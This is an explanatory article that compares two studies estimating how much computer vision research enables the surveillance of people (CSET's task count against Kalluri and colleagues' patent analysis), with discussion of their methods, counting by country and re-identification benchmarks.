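# How much computer vision research enables surveillance, and how much of it comes from China

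## The research tasks that can serve surveillance, and how research is counted

Computer vision is the field of AI that extracts information from images and video, including who people are, where they went and how many there were. Two studies of how much of the field's research enables surveillance reach very different answers. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) put the share at about 6 percent of papers. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) found that most of the papers cited in patents are cited in surveillance patents.

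Computer vision researchers organise their work around tasks, which are the specific problems that papers try to solve. The website Papers With Code, which tracked progress on these tasks, listed more than a thousand in computer vision. Acharya and colleagues picked six from the common and fast-growing ones that could help someone watch a population: face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting and face spoofing detection. They use the term "visual surveillance research" for papers on any of these six tasks. The term refers to what the work could be used for, and all six tasks also have ordinary uses.

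### The six tasks

Face recognition usually takes three steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*. Software finds a face in the picture, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares that list with the lists for known faces. A neural network produces the list, which is called a template, embedding or feature vector. Training on many labelled photographs adjusts the network until pictures of the same person give similar numbers and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) examined four specialist face models, each of which reduces a face to 512 numbers.

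The comparison is usually simple, as the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) notes. One common measure treats two lists, **a** and **b**, as arrows in space and computes the cosine of the angle between them, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|). The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. An operator sets a threshold above which the system declares a match. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, reports that the best current systems miss fewer than 1 percent of true matches at a threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000.

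An error rate like that is tolerable for unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison. But comparing a still from a street camera with a million stored faces in a database, at the same threshold, would bring up about a hundred strangers. Police searches return a ranked list of candidates. NPL (2025), a test report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes the two settings that shape this list: how many top matches to return, and how similar a face must be to be included.

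Person re-identification does without the name. The aim is to match images of the same person across different cameras or times, whoever that person may be. Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification*, describe the usual set-up, in which one picture serves as the query and the software ranks a gallery of pictures by how close each comes to it. The cameras' views do not overlap, so nobody can simply follow the person from one frame to the next. The method resembles face recognition with the whole body in place of the face. Training often uses triplets, each consisting of one picture (the anchor), another of the same person and a third of someone else. The procedure imposes a penalty unless the stranger lies further from the anchor than the match does, by some margin m:

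penalty = max(0, d(anchor, match) − d(anchor, stranger) + m)

where d is the distance between two lists of numbers. Some systems cut the image into horizontal stripes, so that shoes and shoulders each get a description of their own. Another uses the time between two sightings to estimate how likely it is that one person walked from the first camera to the second. With such a system an operator could follow somebody through a railway station without knowing who it is. A shop could study how customers move between aisles. The security use is the more prominent of the two in the research itself, and Asperti and colleagues introduce the whole task by way of the cameras that now fill airports, stadiums and shopping centres.

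Action recognition labels what a person is doing, usually from video, because a single frame often cannot show whether someone is sitting down or standing up. Training requires many labelled clips. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2019) found "hugging", "punch/slap" and "walking the dog" among the labels in use. By then, vendors were selling alerts for people who run, loiter, lie motionless on the floor or enter a forbidden area. Some of these alerts need very little recognition. A loitering alert, for example, goes off when someone stays inside a zone for longer than a set time. Amazon had also opened shops without cashiers, where cameras track what each customer takes off the shelf and puts back.

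Emotion recognition software assigns a face to a category such as anger or happiness based on its expression, which is not the same as a feeling. Acharya and colleagues collected security applications, including one from the British firm WeSee. The firm worked with a law enforcement agency on videos of interviewees, and its chief executive proposed looking for threats in train stations. Researchers at an airport institute in Beijing suggested something similar for passengers. An ordinary use is to let a computer program adjust its responses to the user's apparent mood.

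Crowd counting estimates the number of people in an image. In a sparse scene, software can detect each person and add them up. This fails in dense crowds because people block one another from view, so many methods estimate a density for each small patch of the image and sum over the patches. A patch that contains half a head adds half a person to the total. CSET's definition of the task also includes related work on crowd behaviour. Police can use crowd counting to estimate the size of a protest, and shopping centres can use it to measure footfall.

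The last of the six, face spoofing detection, catches attempts to fool a face recognition system, for instance with a photo or a mask. The software checks for signs such as the texture of paper or the flatness of a screen. Many methods do badly on images from a new source, because the cues they learned may be specific to their training data. A bank might use the technique to protect its login page. The case for counting it as surveillance is weaker than for the other five tasks. Acharya and colleagues argue that it may stop journalists and activists from hiding their identity, but concede that the task is small and that its link to surveillance may be limited.

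Companies sell these techniques for both security and other uses. *Imagining machine vision*, a study of the Chinese industry's publicity, describes a promotional film in which CloudWalk offers face recognition, crowd counting and re-identification together for finance, security, transport and education.

### General-purpose tasks

Much computer vision research addresses problems that are not tied to a particular application. Object detection identifies and locates the things in an image, image segmentation assigns each pixel to an object or region, and denoising removes grain. *Deep learning-enabled medical computer vision* describes detection methods that find signs of disease and segmentation methods that separate overlapping cells under a microscope. Acharya and colleagues looked at the most common tasks in 2019 and found general-purpose ones in roughly half of the 68,400 computer vision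 papers whose tasks they could identify. They did not count these tasks as visual surveillance research because image denoising, for example, is as useful for wedding photos as for security footage.

That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but surveillance also benefits from research outside it. Stanley expected much of the progress on self-driving cars to carry over to surveillance, since a computer that can interpret a street from a moving car can also interpret much of what a fixed camera records. Re-identification is a more direct example. The most cited paper on that task in 2019 reported high accuracy at tracking people across six cameras in a supermarket, and most of the gain came from general improvements in training neural networks.

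Rubab and colleagues provide newer evidence that models can learn facial identity as a by-product of other training. They tested whether the numbers one model produces for a face could be matched with another model's, and included models that nobody had trained for face recognition. Two of these, CLIP and ALIGN, learned from pictures paired with text. Comparing their numbers directly failed almost completely. After a simple rotation aligned one model's numbers with the other's, the top-ranked face belonged to the right person about 95 percent of the time. The test used frontal photographs of celebrities who were not included in the alignment step.

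The boundary has also moved since CSET drew it. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) describes models that take both images and text. A camera's owner can ask in everyday words for an alert when, for example, children walk on the lawn, without anyone first training the model on that event. The results are still unreliable, and most of these models count poorly, but a single general-purpose system can now attempt several of the six tasks.

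The wording of papers can also make it hard to tell whether the research involves people. Kalluri and colleagues read a hundred papers closely and found some that use "object" for people as well as things. One paper, presented as work on object classification, never mentions humans in its text, but the small print of its first figure includes the classes "person" and "person sitting".

### Tying a paper to surveillance

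One way to link research to surveillance is by the task that a paper names. Acharya and colleagues trained a language model to pick out task names from titles and abstracts, then searched the output for 39 terms that stand for the six tasks. This method shows what problem a paper's researchers set out to solve, but not whether anyone built anything with the result. It works for very large numbers of papers, including recent ones.

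The count can also include papers that have little to do with surveillance and miss others that enable it. "Face detection" is one of the 39 terms, so a paper that helps a camera focus on faces could count as visual surveillance research, while a better object detector would not, even if a police supplier adopted it. The count also excludes classified work and unpublished company research. Acharya and colleagues add that even the best publication data would not reveal a country's surveillance capabilities, which also depend on how many cameras it has installed, what its government can do with the data, and which institutions constrain surveillance.

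The other way is to follow a paper forward to the patents that cite it. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention for a limited period in return for a public description. It cites earlier work because the invention builds on that work or because the inventor has to show how the invention differs from it. A patent that cites a paper is a downstream patent of that paper.

Kalluri and colleagues used an existing set of paper–patent links to trace papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most cited venue, from 1990 to 2020 to their downstream patents. Manual checks found that over 99 percent of the links in the set were correct and that it included 78 percent of all real links. The team counted a downstream patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance indicators, such as "pedestrian"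 or "surveillance".

Patents are closer to actual use than papers are, because someone has described an application and thought it worth paying to protect. Their citations also identify research that a list of tasks would miss. For example, surveillance patents often cite papers on background subtraction, which separates moving objects from a still scene, even though those papers may not mention people.

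Still, a patent's citation of a paper is weak evidence that the invention depends on it. Applicants cite some papers only as background, and patent examiners add others. Companies patent many things they never sell, and a government can run a surveillance system that involves no patent citing the relevant research. Neither method directly measures the use of surveillance systems. Patents also lag behind research. Kalluri and colleagues allow three to four years between a paper and a patent that cites it, so they dropped papers from 2018 and 2019 from their comparison over time.

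### Counting papers by country

Bibliometric studies usually assign a paper to the countries where its authors' institutions are, regardless of the authors' nationalities. Under full counting, a paper with authors at Tsinghua University in China and Carnegie Mellon University in the United States counts as one paper for each country, so the national totals add up to more than the number of papers. Fractional counting gives each country half a paper, so the paper is counted only once in total. Acharya and colleagues use fractional counting and divide by country rather than by author, so a paper with three authors in Britain and one in the United States still counts as half a paper for each country.

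The choice between full and fractional counting matters most for countries that often collaborate internationally. Between 2015 and 2019, 56 percent of American visual surveillance papers had co-authors abroad, compared with 21 percent of Chinese ones. Fractional counting therefore cuts the American total by 30 percent, from 1,894 papers to 1,326, and the Chinese total by only 11 percent, from 6,293 to 5,600. China ranks first under both methods, but the ratio of Chinese to American papers rises from 3.3 to 4.2 under fractional counting, and the United States drops from second place to third, behind India.

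The specialisation ratio measures whether a country concentrates on a subfield. It divides the country's share of the subfield by its share of the wider field, so a figure above 1 means unusual concentration. Neither count shows this, because a country may lead in surveillance papers simply because it leads in computer vision as a whole. The numbers below are invented.

| | Papers in the wider field | Papers in the subfield | Portion of the field | Portion of the subfield | Specialisation ratio |
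|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Country A | 40,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Country B | 5,000 | 500 | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |

Country A publishes four times as many papers in the subfield as Country B. Yet it gives the subfield one paper in twenty, exactly as the world does, while Country B gives it one in ten. (The ratio comes out the same if one divides the subfield's share of a country's own papers by its share of the world's.)

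Large producers cannot score very high on this measure. If Country A wrote every paper in the subfield, its ratio would still be only 2.5, while Country B's could reach 20. The result also depends on the choice of wider field. If Country A writes 40 percent of computer vision papers but only 30 percent of all AI papers, its ratio for the same subfield rises to 40/30, or about 1.3, when measured against AI as a whole. The excess over 1 comes entirely from Country A's leaning towards computer vision.

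## The view that surveillance is a small and steady part of computer vision

To reach their figure of about 6 percent, Acharya and colleagues started with a collection of papers that CSET had merged from six sources, including Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, China National Knowledge Infrastructure and the preprint site arXiv. With duplicates removed, the collection held more than 100 million publications.

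### From 100 million papers to 39 terms

A language model called SciBERT identified the computer vision papers. It learned to recognize them from arXiv preprints, which carry subject labels, and then sorted the rest of the collection. It worked only on English text, so the world totals below cover only English-language research.

Acharya and colleagues trained a second model, SciREX, on data from Papers With Code to identify the names of tasks. From 68,400 computer vision papers published in 2019, the model extracted over a million terms, most of which appeared in fewer than ten papers. Only about a hundred appeared in 200 or more. The team reviewed those by hand and found that most were general-purpose, and that surveillance of people was the most common specific application. Face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition and emotion recognition came from this list. The team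 also added two smaller tasks, crowd counting and face spoofing detection, because they had grown quickly between 2018 and 2019.

Researchers often use several names for one task, so the team next collected synonyms. SciREX groups terms within a paper that seem to refer to the same thing; for example, it often grouped "HAR" with "activity recognition". To be considered, a term had to be grouped with the task in at least 5 percent of the papers where the term appeared, and adding it had to increase the task's paper count by at least 5 percent. The team then looked the term up on Papers With Code or, if it wasn't there, checked the ten most cited papers that used it. They rejected "spoofing attacks" because many of the top papers were about fooling iris, finger or palmprint logins. After three rounds, the search found no new terms. The team counts 39 terms in the final list, although the table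 in the brief has 40.

### A steady share of a growing field

By this count, researchers published roughly 260,000 computer vision papers between 2015 and 2019, and about 14,000 of them (5.5 percent) named at least one of the six tasks. That share stayed fairly stable over the five years, but researchers published many more surveillance papers each year because computer vision was growing much faster than academic research as a whole, which grew by about 2 percent a year. They published 3,713 surveillance papers in 2019 alone.

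The trend in surveillance's share is easier to trust than its level. If the term list wrongly includes some papers and misses others at about the same rate every year, those errors will affect the level but not the trend. The share also stayed flat even though the choice of tasks was biased towards finding growth. The team picked tasks that were common in 2019 or had just grown fast, so a task that was popular in 2015 and then faded would have been left out.

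The size of the share depends on what is counted. When Acharya and colleagues also counted all papers with general terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety", the share was still less than 7 percent. This added at most about 4,000 papers over five years. But only 26 percent of the computer vision papers with these general terms also named one of the six tasks. Some of the others may be about vehicles or satellite images, but the six tasks clearly miss a good deal of work that its authors connect with surveillance.

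General-purpose research matters far more to the total. About 34,000 papers from 2019, half of that year's total, named common general-purpose tasks. That is nine times the number of visual surveillance papers. If one in ten of them counted as enabling surveillance, and none were in the count already, the share for 2019 would nearly double, from 5.4 to 10.4 percent. Reading abstracts isn't enough to determine the right fraction. Although 5.5 percent is a reasonable estimate of how much research names a task of watching people, it is a poor guide to how much research helps with that task. Acharya and colleagues call their analysis conservative.

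### Growth by task

The total is stable, but the tasks differ widely. Papers on person re-identification rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, or about 41 percent a year. Crowd analysis reached 189 papers in 2019 and face spoofing detection reached 83. Both had grown by more than 30 percent a year, which would put them at no more than about 66 and 29 papers in 2015.

Face recognition was much larger, with over a thousand papers in 2019, but it grew slowly. The three fast-growing tasks together made up less than a quarter of that year's visual surveillance papers, so they could grow this fast without raising the total much.

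Crowd counting and spoofing detection were included because they grew fast, so their growth partly reflects how they were selected. Re-identification was included for its size, which makes its growth more informative. It was also the only one of the three to reach well into the hundreds of papers a year.

### What the terms catch and miss

Like "face detection", the terms "person detection" and "activity recognition" are broad enough to include work unrelated to surveillance. The list counts "person detection" as re-identification, but a car can brake for pedestrians without needing to recognise them later. Including that term may have inflated the re-identification figures, and the brief does not break the count down by term. "Activity recognition" covers software for detecting patients' falls as well as software for flagging loitering.

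Another problem is that researchers also use the abbreviations "re-ID" and "reID" for animals and vehicles. *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for re-identifying people, vehicles and wildlife, and a new set of fish images for testing it. A paper about re-identifying only fish could still match the list.

In other places the list is too narrow. It has no term for gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, and it includes "person detection" but not "pedestrian detection". Papers on these subjects count only if they also name a listed task. Relying on titles and abstracts can also miss papers that mention surveillance only in their main text. According to the *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which maintains CSET's collection together with CSET, 51 percent of articles across all fields in the current version have no abstract,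 so a model can use only their titles.

Other gaps are deliberate. Acharya and colleagues left out vehicle re-identification, and with it much of the work on following cars, because they wanted to measure the surveillance of people. They left out face alignment, which rotates and scales a face before recognition, because it also improves photo filters, and anomaly detection because it is used in too many fields. They left out "video surveillance" because it names an application rather than a particular research problem, so a count of it is hard to interpret. They also excluded biometric logins and gesture control for games, as neighbouring applications of the same research.

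These reasons make sense for a study of tasks, but most of the exclusions lower the share of research counted as surveillance. Police who track a suspect's car are watching a person, and a better face alignment method helps face recognition even if it also has other uses.

No choice of terms could bring in classified or unpublished company research. ETO has no way of knowing how much of this research exists, according to its *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, an online tool built on the same collection. One would expect a lot of it in surveillance.

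### After 2019

No comparable count by task was found for the years after 2019. The closest source, ETO's Research Almanac, counts English-language computer vision papers from 2019 to 2024 but does not divide them by task. Its national figures imply a world total of about 570,000, or 95,000 a year, compared with 52,000 a year in CSET's earlier period. The two figures come from different sources and models, and the newest years may be incomplete. If the surveillance share had stayed at 5.5 percent, the later total would include about 31,000 visual surveillance papers, but the share may well have changed.

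Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) later counted papers in a neighbouring specialty, detecting or identifying people from drones and other aircraft. Their paper, *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, reports more than 1,600 from the previous ten years, with a rising trend. The search accepted titles with the word "object" in place of "person", so the count must include some papers that are not about people. It also checked only titles, so it would have missed some relevant papers. The result suggests that interest in watching people from the air has grown, but it cannot show whether surveillance makes up a larger share of computer vision than before.

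Test scores are easier to follow than paper counts. The supermarket images used in the most cited re-identification paper of 2019 come from Market-1501, a set of 32,668 images of 1,501 people taken by six cameras on the campus of Tsinghua University. Researchers usually report two scores. Rank-1 accuracy is the percentage of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also reflects how high the person's other pictures rank. If a search has two correct pictures and they rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, which averages to 75 percent. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all searches.

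Li and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones on Market-1501 and on MSMT17, a harder set with 4,101 people and 15 indoor and outdoor cameras:

| Method | Year | Market-1501 rank-1 | Market-1501 mAP | MSMT17 rank-1 | MSMT17 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 2018 | 93.8% | 81.6% | 68.2% | 40.4% |
| OSNet | 2019 | 94.8% | 84.9% | 78.7% | 52.9% |
| TransReID | 2021 | 95.2% | 88.9% | 85.3% | 67.4% |
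| FM-ReID | 2026 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 79.8% |

On Market-1501, rank-1 accuracy has risen by little more than two points in eight years. Asperti and colleagues describe the benchmarks for methods trained on labelled images as almost saturated. That description fits Market-1501 better than MSMT17, where mAP has nearly doubled since 2018 but is still about 20 points below the maximum. Researchers have also turned to harder versions of the problem. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 90.2 percent rank-1 accuracy on a test in which people change their clothes.

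When scores are this close together, small gains may come from the rules of the test. The Market-1501 rules exclude pictures of the right person taken by the same camera as the query, so every remaining picture from that camera shows somebody else. A method can raise its score by ranking all of those pictures lower. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) examined a program from a course project that used camera and time information to improve its rankings. The program gained 2.30 points of mAP, but a simple penalty on same-camera pictures gained 2.19 by itself. A better-designed version used the time information to gain about 3.4 points more than the penalty alone.

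Saturated benchmarks are also a poor guide to how a system would perform on other cameras. In *Person Re-ID in 2025*, Balasubramanian (2026), who works for the company MoiiAi, tested 11 models on nine image datasets. OSNet scored 83.6 percent mAP on Market-1501 but 3.4 percent on MSMT17, a drop Balasubramanian attributes to over-specialisation. A larger model, CLIP-ReID, generalised better. After training on MSMT17, it scored 66.2 percent there and 50.6 percent on Market-1501, but only 7.9 percent on photographs of celebrities. An operator with a new camera network could not count on scores close to the published ones without further training on local images.

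CLIP-ReID and FM-ReID both adapt general-purpose vision models to re-identification, so much of the progress on this task still depends on research outside CSET's six surveillance tasks.

### Repeating the count

Two of the original sources have since closed. Microsoft announced in May 2021 that it would retire its academic search website at the end of that year, and Microsoft Research confirmed that Microsoft Academic Graph would get no further updates. CSET's collection now uses OpenAlex, an open database, instead. Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, though its data remains public. Niels, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, launched a revival in May 2026. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that it held about 3,000 test results after one week.

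Researchers could still repeat the study despite these closures. The old Papers With Code data could train a model to find tasks, though it would lack task names that came into use after the site closed. CSET has put its search queries online. Its merged collection is not public, but an outside team could start with the subject labels that ETO publishes for papers in OpenAlex and updates monthly.

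The results would not be directly comparable with the old ones. ETO now lists five sources, and only two of them, arXiv and Papers With Code, were among the original six. The collection has also lost access to many journals based in China, and a newer model, SPECTER, has replaced SciBERT for finding computer vision papers. Any of these changes could shift the surveillance share by a percentage point or so even if the research had not changed. A new count would therefore have to redo 2015 to 2019 to make those years comparable with later ones.

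## The view that most computer vision feeds surveillance, and why the figures differ

Kalluri and colleagues argue that surveillance runs through the whole field of computer vision, including work that its authors regard as neutral, and is not just one application among many. They made the argument in a 2023 preprint, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025. Abeba Birhane, one of the team, said in a press release from Trinity College Dublin that they had found surveillance to be pervasive and normalised, contrary to the usual story that only a small portion of the research is harmful.

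Much depends on how the researchers define surveillance. They use the sociologist Gary Marx's definition, which covers any entity "gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons". It doesn't require that anyone be named or that the watcher intend harm. To defend this broad definition, they argue, drawing on surveillance studies, that people who know they could be watched may become afraid and censor themselves. A technology can therefore exert control just by making monitoring possible, on this argument.

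### Reading a hundred papers and their patents

The first of the team's two methods was close reading. They randomly selected 100 pairs, each consisting of a CVPR paper from 2010 to 2020 and a patent that cites it. Six people read the documents line by line, including the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each technology extracts. They would therefore record a method for recognising faces in a street under body parts, not spaces.

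| What the data is about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" and the like | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

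Of the papers, 90 percent extract data about humans and 71 percent target bodies or body parts. For the patents, the figures are 86 and 65 percent. In a sample of a hundred papers, chance alone could shift the 71 percent by about nine points either way, which still leaves a clear majority.

The 90 percent figure is less firm because it includes papers about human spaces. The team counts these because people have fewer places to go unobserved once software can interpret homes, streets and town squares. But the category also includes a paper about dividing a scene into objects, which uses a picture of the inside of an office as its example.

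Even the firmer figure covers only whom the data is about. The team also looked at who receives the data and what they do with it, which matters a great deal in their account of surveillance. But the documents cover these points too unevenly for the team to tally them. Some patents are explicit, and one suggests automated patrols of the United States' borders with Canada and Mexico. The readers also searched for any technology that would keep the data entirely under the control of the person it describes, and found none.

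### Searching the patents for words

The team searched the full set of over 19,000 CVPR papers and over 23,000 patents for words they had noted as signs of human data during the close reading. They first tested each word by reading ten randomly chosen patents that contained it, and dropped words that often meant something else, such as "store", which patents often use for computer memory. The final list has 57 terms. Some clearly point to human data, such as "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "prisoner", while others are everyday words, including "hand", "face", "office", "recommend" and "ad".

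By this measure, 50 percent of the CVPR papers from the 1990s with at least one downstream patent were used in surveillance patents, compared with 79 percent of those from the 2010s. The number of papers used in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, mostly because the number with any downstream patent rose 3.5-fold, from 664 to 2,327. The proportion used in surveillance patents grew by a factor of about 1.6. Papers that appear only in other patents also increased, from about 330 to 490, although the preprint describes their number as relatively stable.

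The typical words in the papers' titles also changed, from words such as "shape" and "edge" in the 1990s to "semantic", "action" and "person" in the 2010s. This evidence doesn't depend on patents, so it supports a real shift towards studying people, though it can't show how large the shift was.

Kalluri and colleagues then asked whether a few institutions or specialties were responsible. Among institutions with at least ten patented papers, 74 percent had a majority of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 69 percent of subfields, or 77 percent counting those with exactly half. The team calls this a fieldwide norm, and it is evidence against the idea that a few rogue institutions are responsible. But these figures add less information to the overall average than they seem to. If every institution had ten patented papers and each paper had a 65 percent chance of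 being cited in a surveillance patent, about 75 percent of institutions would have a majority cited that way.

### Testing the word search

There seems to be no detailed published critique of this method, but its rules suggest some tests. A paper counts if any one of its downstream patents contains any one of the 57 terms. Roughly 11,000 of the 23,000 patents do, or 48 percent. Suppose each patent that cites a paper had this same chance of matching, independently of the others. A paper with k patents would then count with probability

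1 − (1 − 0.48)^k

The chance is 48 percent for a paper cited by one patent, 73 percent for two, 86 percent for three and 96 percent for five. Patents that cite the same paper tend to cover similar subjects, so the real effect is weaker, but a paper's chance of counting still depends on how many patents cite it as well as on its subject. If more patents cite each paper from the 2010s than each paper from the 1990s, that would explain part of the rise from 50 to 79 percent. Recording the fraction of each paper's patents that match would remove the effect.

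Some of the word matches may also be false, because a patent can mention a robot's hand or the face of a cube. Ten patents per word is a small sample for checking this. Even if all ten used a word in the intended sense, up to 26 percent of all its matches could still be false, at the 95 percent confidence level.

However, the close reading suggests that the list also misses many patents about people. The readers found human data in 86 percent of their patents, whereas the search flagged only 48 percent of the full set, although the samples and definitions aren't identical. The one-match rule is therefore a bigger concern than the words on the list.

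### Calling people objects

Kalluri and colleagues argue that surveillance looks rarer than it is because the field's vocabulary hides it, especially by calling people "objects". One paper explicitly uses the word for human body parts as well as for the things people handle. Another calls anything a surveillance system follows a "moving object". Once some papers have set this convention, others can discuss objects without mentioning people. The team describes one such paper, on finding the salient regions of images. Its text and figures include no humans, but its test data include people walking on a pavement.

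Two of the team went further in interviews for 404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. Myra Cheng said that using "object" to mean humans is dehumanising and makes the consequences for people easier to ignore. Kalluri said there had been a concerted effort in patent law to give the word that meaning.

It is hard to show that researchers use the word to conceal anything. A researcher whose program handles cars and people in the same way has an innocent reason to use one word for both. Whatever the motive, the usage affects measurement, because CSET's model used only titles and abstracts and so could not count a paper in which people appear only in the figures or the test data.

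### The team's replies and the reception

The team responds to the objection that bad actors can misuse any technology by saying that it counted only uses described in the papers and patents themselves. This response works well for the close reading but less well for the word search, because researchers may have had nothing to do with the patents that cite their paper. A described use may also be harmless, such as a car detecting pedestrians to avoid them.

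Luca Soldaini, another member of the team, addressed that example in the 404 Media interview. He said that self-driving cars record pedestrians without their consent and that police have asked for the footage as evidence. So a safety system can end up serving surveillance. But in this case the police need the recording, not the detection software, and an ordinary dashboard camera could have supplied the same evidence.

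The team also suggests that its figures may be a lower bound, because vague wording hides some human data and because, for a small number of patents, only the abstract could be searched. The incomplete set of paper–patent links would also lower the count. However, the one-match rule and the everyday words raise it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Outside comment has been favourable. In an article accompanying the *Nature* paper, Jathan Sadowski wrote of an "intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by the military, police and companies (quoted in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*). In *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of AI researchers recall that the study made them question whether their own research agendas would enable oppression. Both responses accept the findings without testing the method.

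Some coverage went beyond the evidence. Scimex ran the headline "Most computer-vision research is for spying on people", and 404 Media reported that the vast majority of the research leads to technology that surveils humans. The team's two methods exclude papers that no patent cites, so they can't support claims about all computer-vision research.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main figures answer different questions:

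| Figure | Which papers | What counts as surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | All English-language computer vision papers, 2015–2019 | The title or abstract names one of six tasks |
| 79% | CVPR papers from the 2010s with a downstream patent | At least one such patent contains one of 57 terms |
| 90% | 100 CVPR papers with a downstream patent, 2010–2020 | The paper extracts data about people or their spaces |

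The patent condition explains a good part of the gap, and the preprint's sample sizes allow a rough estimate of how much. The preprint gives a total of 11,917 patented papers for its comparison over time, but this is probably the number of all CVPR papers from those years. The 1990s and 2010s together had only 2,991 patented papers, so the 2000s would have needed almost 9,000, or about 900 a year, compared with fewer than 300 a year in the 2010s. If the 2000s had about 2,000 patented papers, and the share of them used in surveillance patents was between the shares for the other two decades, then roughly 3,500 of the 11,917 papers, or about 30 percent, were used in surveillance patents.

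Dropping the patent condition would thus cut the higher figure by more than half, to 30 percent. That would still be about five times CSET's 5.5 percent, and the remaining difference must come from the definition and the choice of papers. The definition surely accounts for much of it. Pedestrian detection and hand tracking involve human bodies, but neither is among CSET's six tasks. Acharya and colleagues also exclude general-purpose work such as object detection, whereas Kalluri and colleagues count a paper on object detection if its pictures show people.

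The choice of papers probably matters too. CSET's collection covers the whole field, including many rarely cited papers, while companies looking for ideas to build on have good reason to read CVPR papers. But nobody seems to have applied both definitions to the same papers, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of papers. Classifying a few hundred random papers from CSET's collection with Kalluri and colleagues' categories would largely answer that question.

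The trends are easier to reconcile. Acharya and colleagues found a flat share from 2015 to 2019, and Kalluri and colleagues found a rise between the 1990s and the 2010s. The two comparisons overlap only from 2015 to 2017, so the field's focus on people could have grown earlier and then levelled off.

The 6 percent and 79 percent figures measure different things. The higher figure measures how often patents that mention people draw on the field's leading research, though the one-match rule inflates it somewhat.

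### Surveillance without a named task

A count of named tasks works only as long as surveillance depends on research that names those tasks. That assumption is already doubtful for vehicles, which CSET left out. Bondank (2026) argues in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock, a company that promised to read licence plates, has built a system that can track dissenters. Kalluri and colleagues' broader definition handles this case better because their list includes "license plate".

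General-purpose models are a harder problem. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, studied instance search, in which software looks through footage for one specific object, such as a suspect's car. They trained models on video images of many kinds of objects, once with people included and once with every person removed, and then tested whether the models could find the same person again. One model, based on CLIP, scored 88.7 percent mean average precision (mAP) after training with people and 86.8 percent without them.

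CLIP's original training pictures surely included people, so the team also trained the same design from scratch. That model scored 79.7 percent when its training data included people and 78.4 percent when it didn't. The ability to tell people apart seems to come from learning to tell things apart in general.

These scores may overstate how useful that ability would be to an operator, because they come from a video dataset that is fairly easy for the purpose. On Market-1501, the standard re-identification test, the CLIP-based model trained without people scored only 23.5 percent mAP, compared with over 90 percent for the best specialised method. It may also have relied heavily on clothing. On another standard test, it scored 33.8 percent with pictures of the whole person and 25.6 percent with the upper clothing alone, so a change of clothes would probably often defeat it.

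The team also tried to remove the ability with two safeguards. One detects people and keeps them out of the searchable index, and the other trains the model to give dissimilar descriptions to pictures of the same person. Together they cut the CLIP-based model's score for people on the video dataset from 86.8 to 1.7 percent, while its score for other objects fell from 89.9 to 82.0 percent. The training safeguard was easier to get around, because searching for a cropped part of a person or for their bag restored some matches.

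Face recognition shows a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) tested 41 publicly available vision-language models, which handle both images and text. One setup, without any further training, recognised 96.77 percent of true matches on a well-known set of face photographs, at a threshold that wrongly matched 1 percent of pairs of different people. That is impressive for a model not built for faces, but the best dedicated systems miss fewer matches at a threshold a hundred times stricter. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) reports that general models perform worse than dedicated face networks, especially on images taken in uncontrolled conditions, but become competitive after further training on faces. A surveillance developer can therefore start from general research and add a fairly small amount of specialised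 work.

Video monitoring may change more, because vision-language models are cheap to run and don't need training for each new kind of event. Stanley puts the cost of analysing video with Google's Gemini at roughly 10 cents an hour, which would be less than $900 a year for a camera running continuously. The models' main weakness is accuracy. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a bias towards normality. When asked directly whether a surveillance video shows something abnormal, the models often fail to recognise a crime or play it down. The paper attributes this to training data in which ordinary scenes are far more common than crimes, and proposes having a second model question the first about what it saw.

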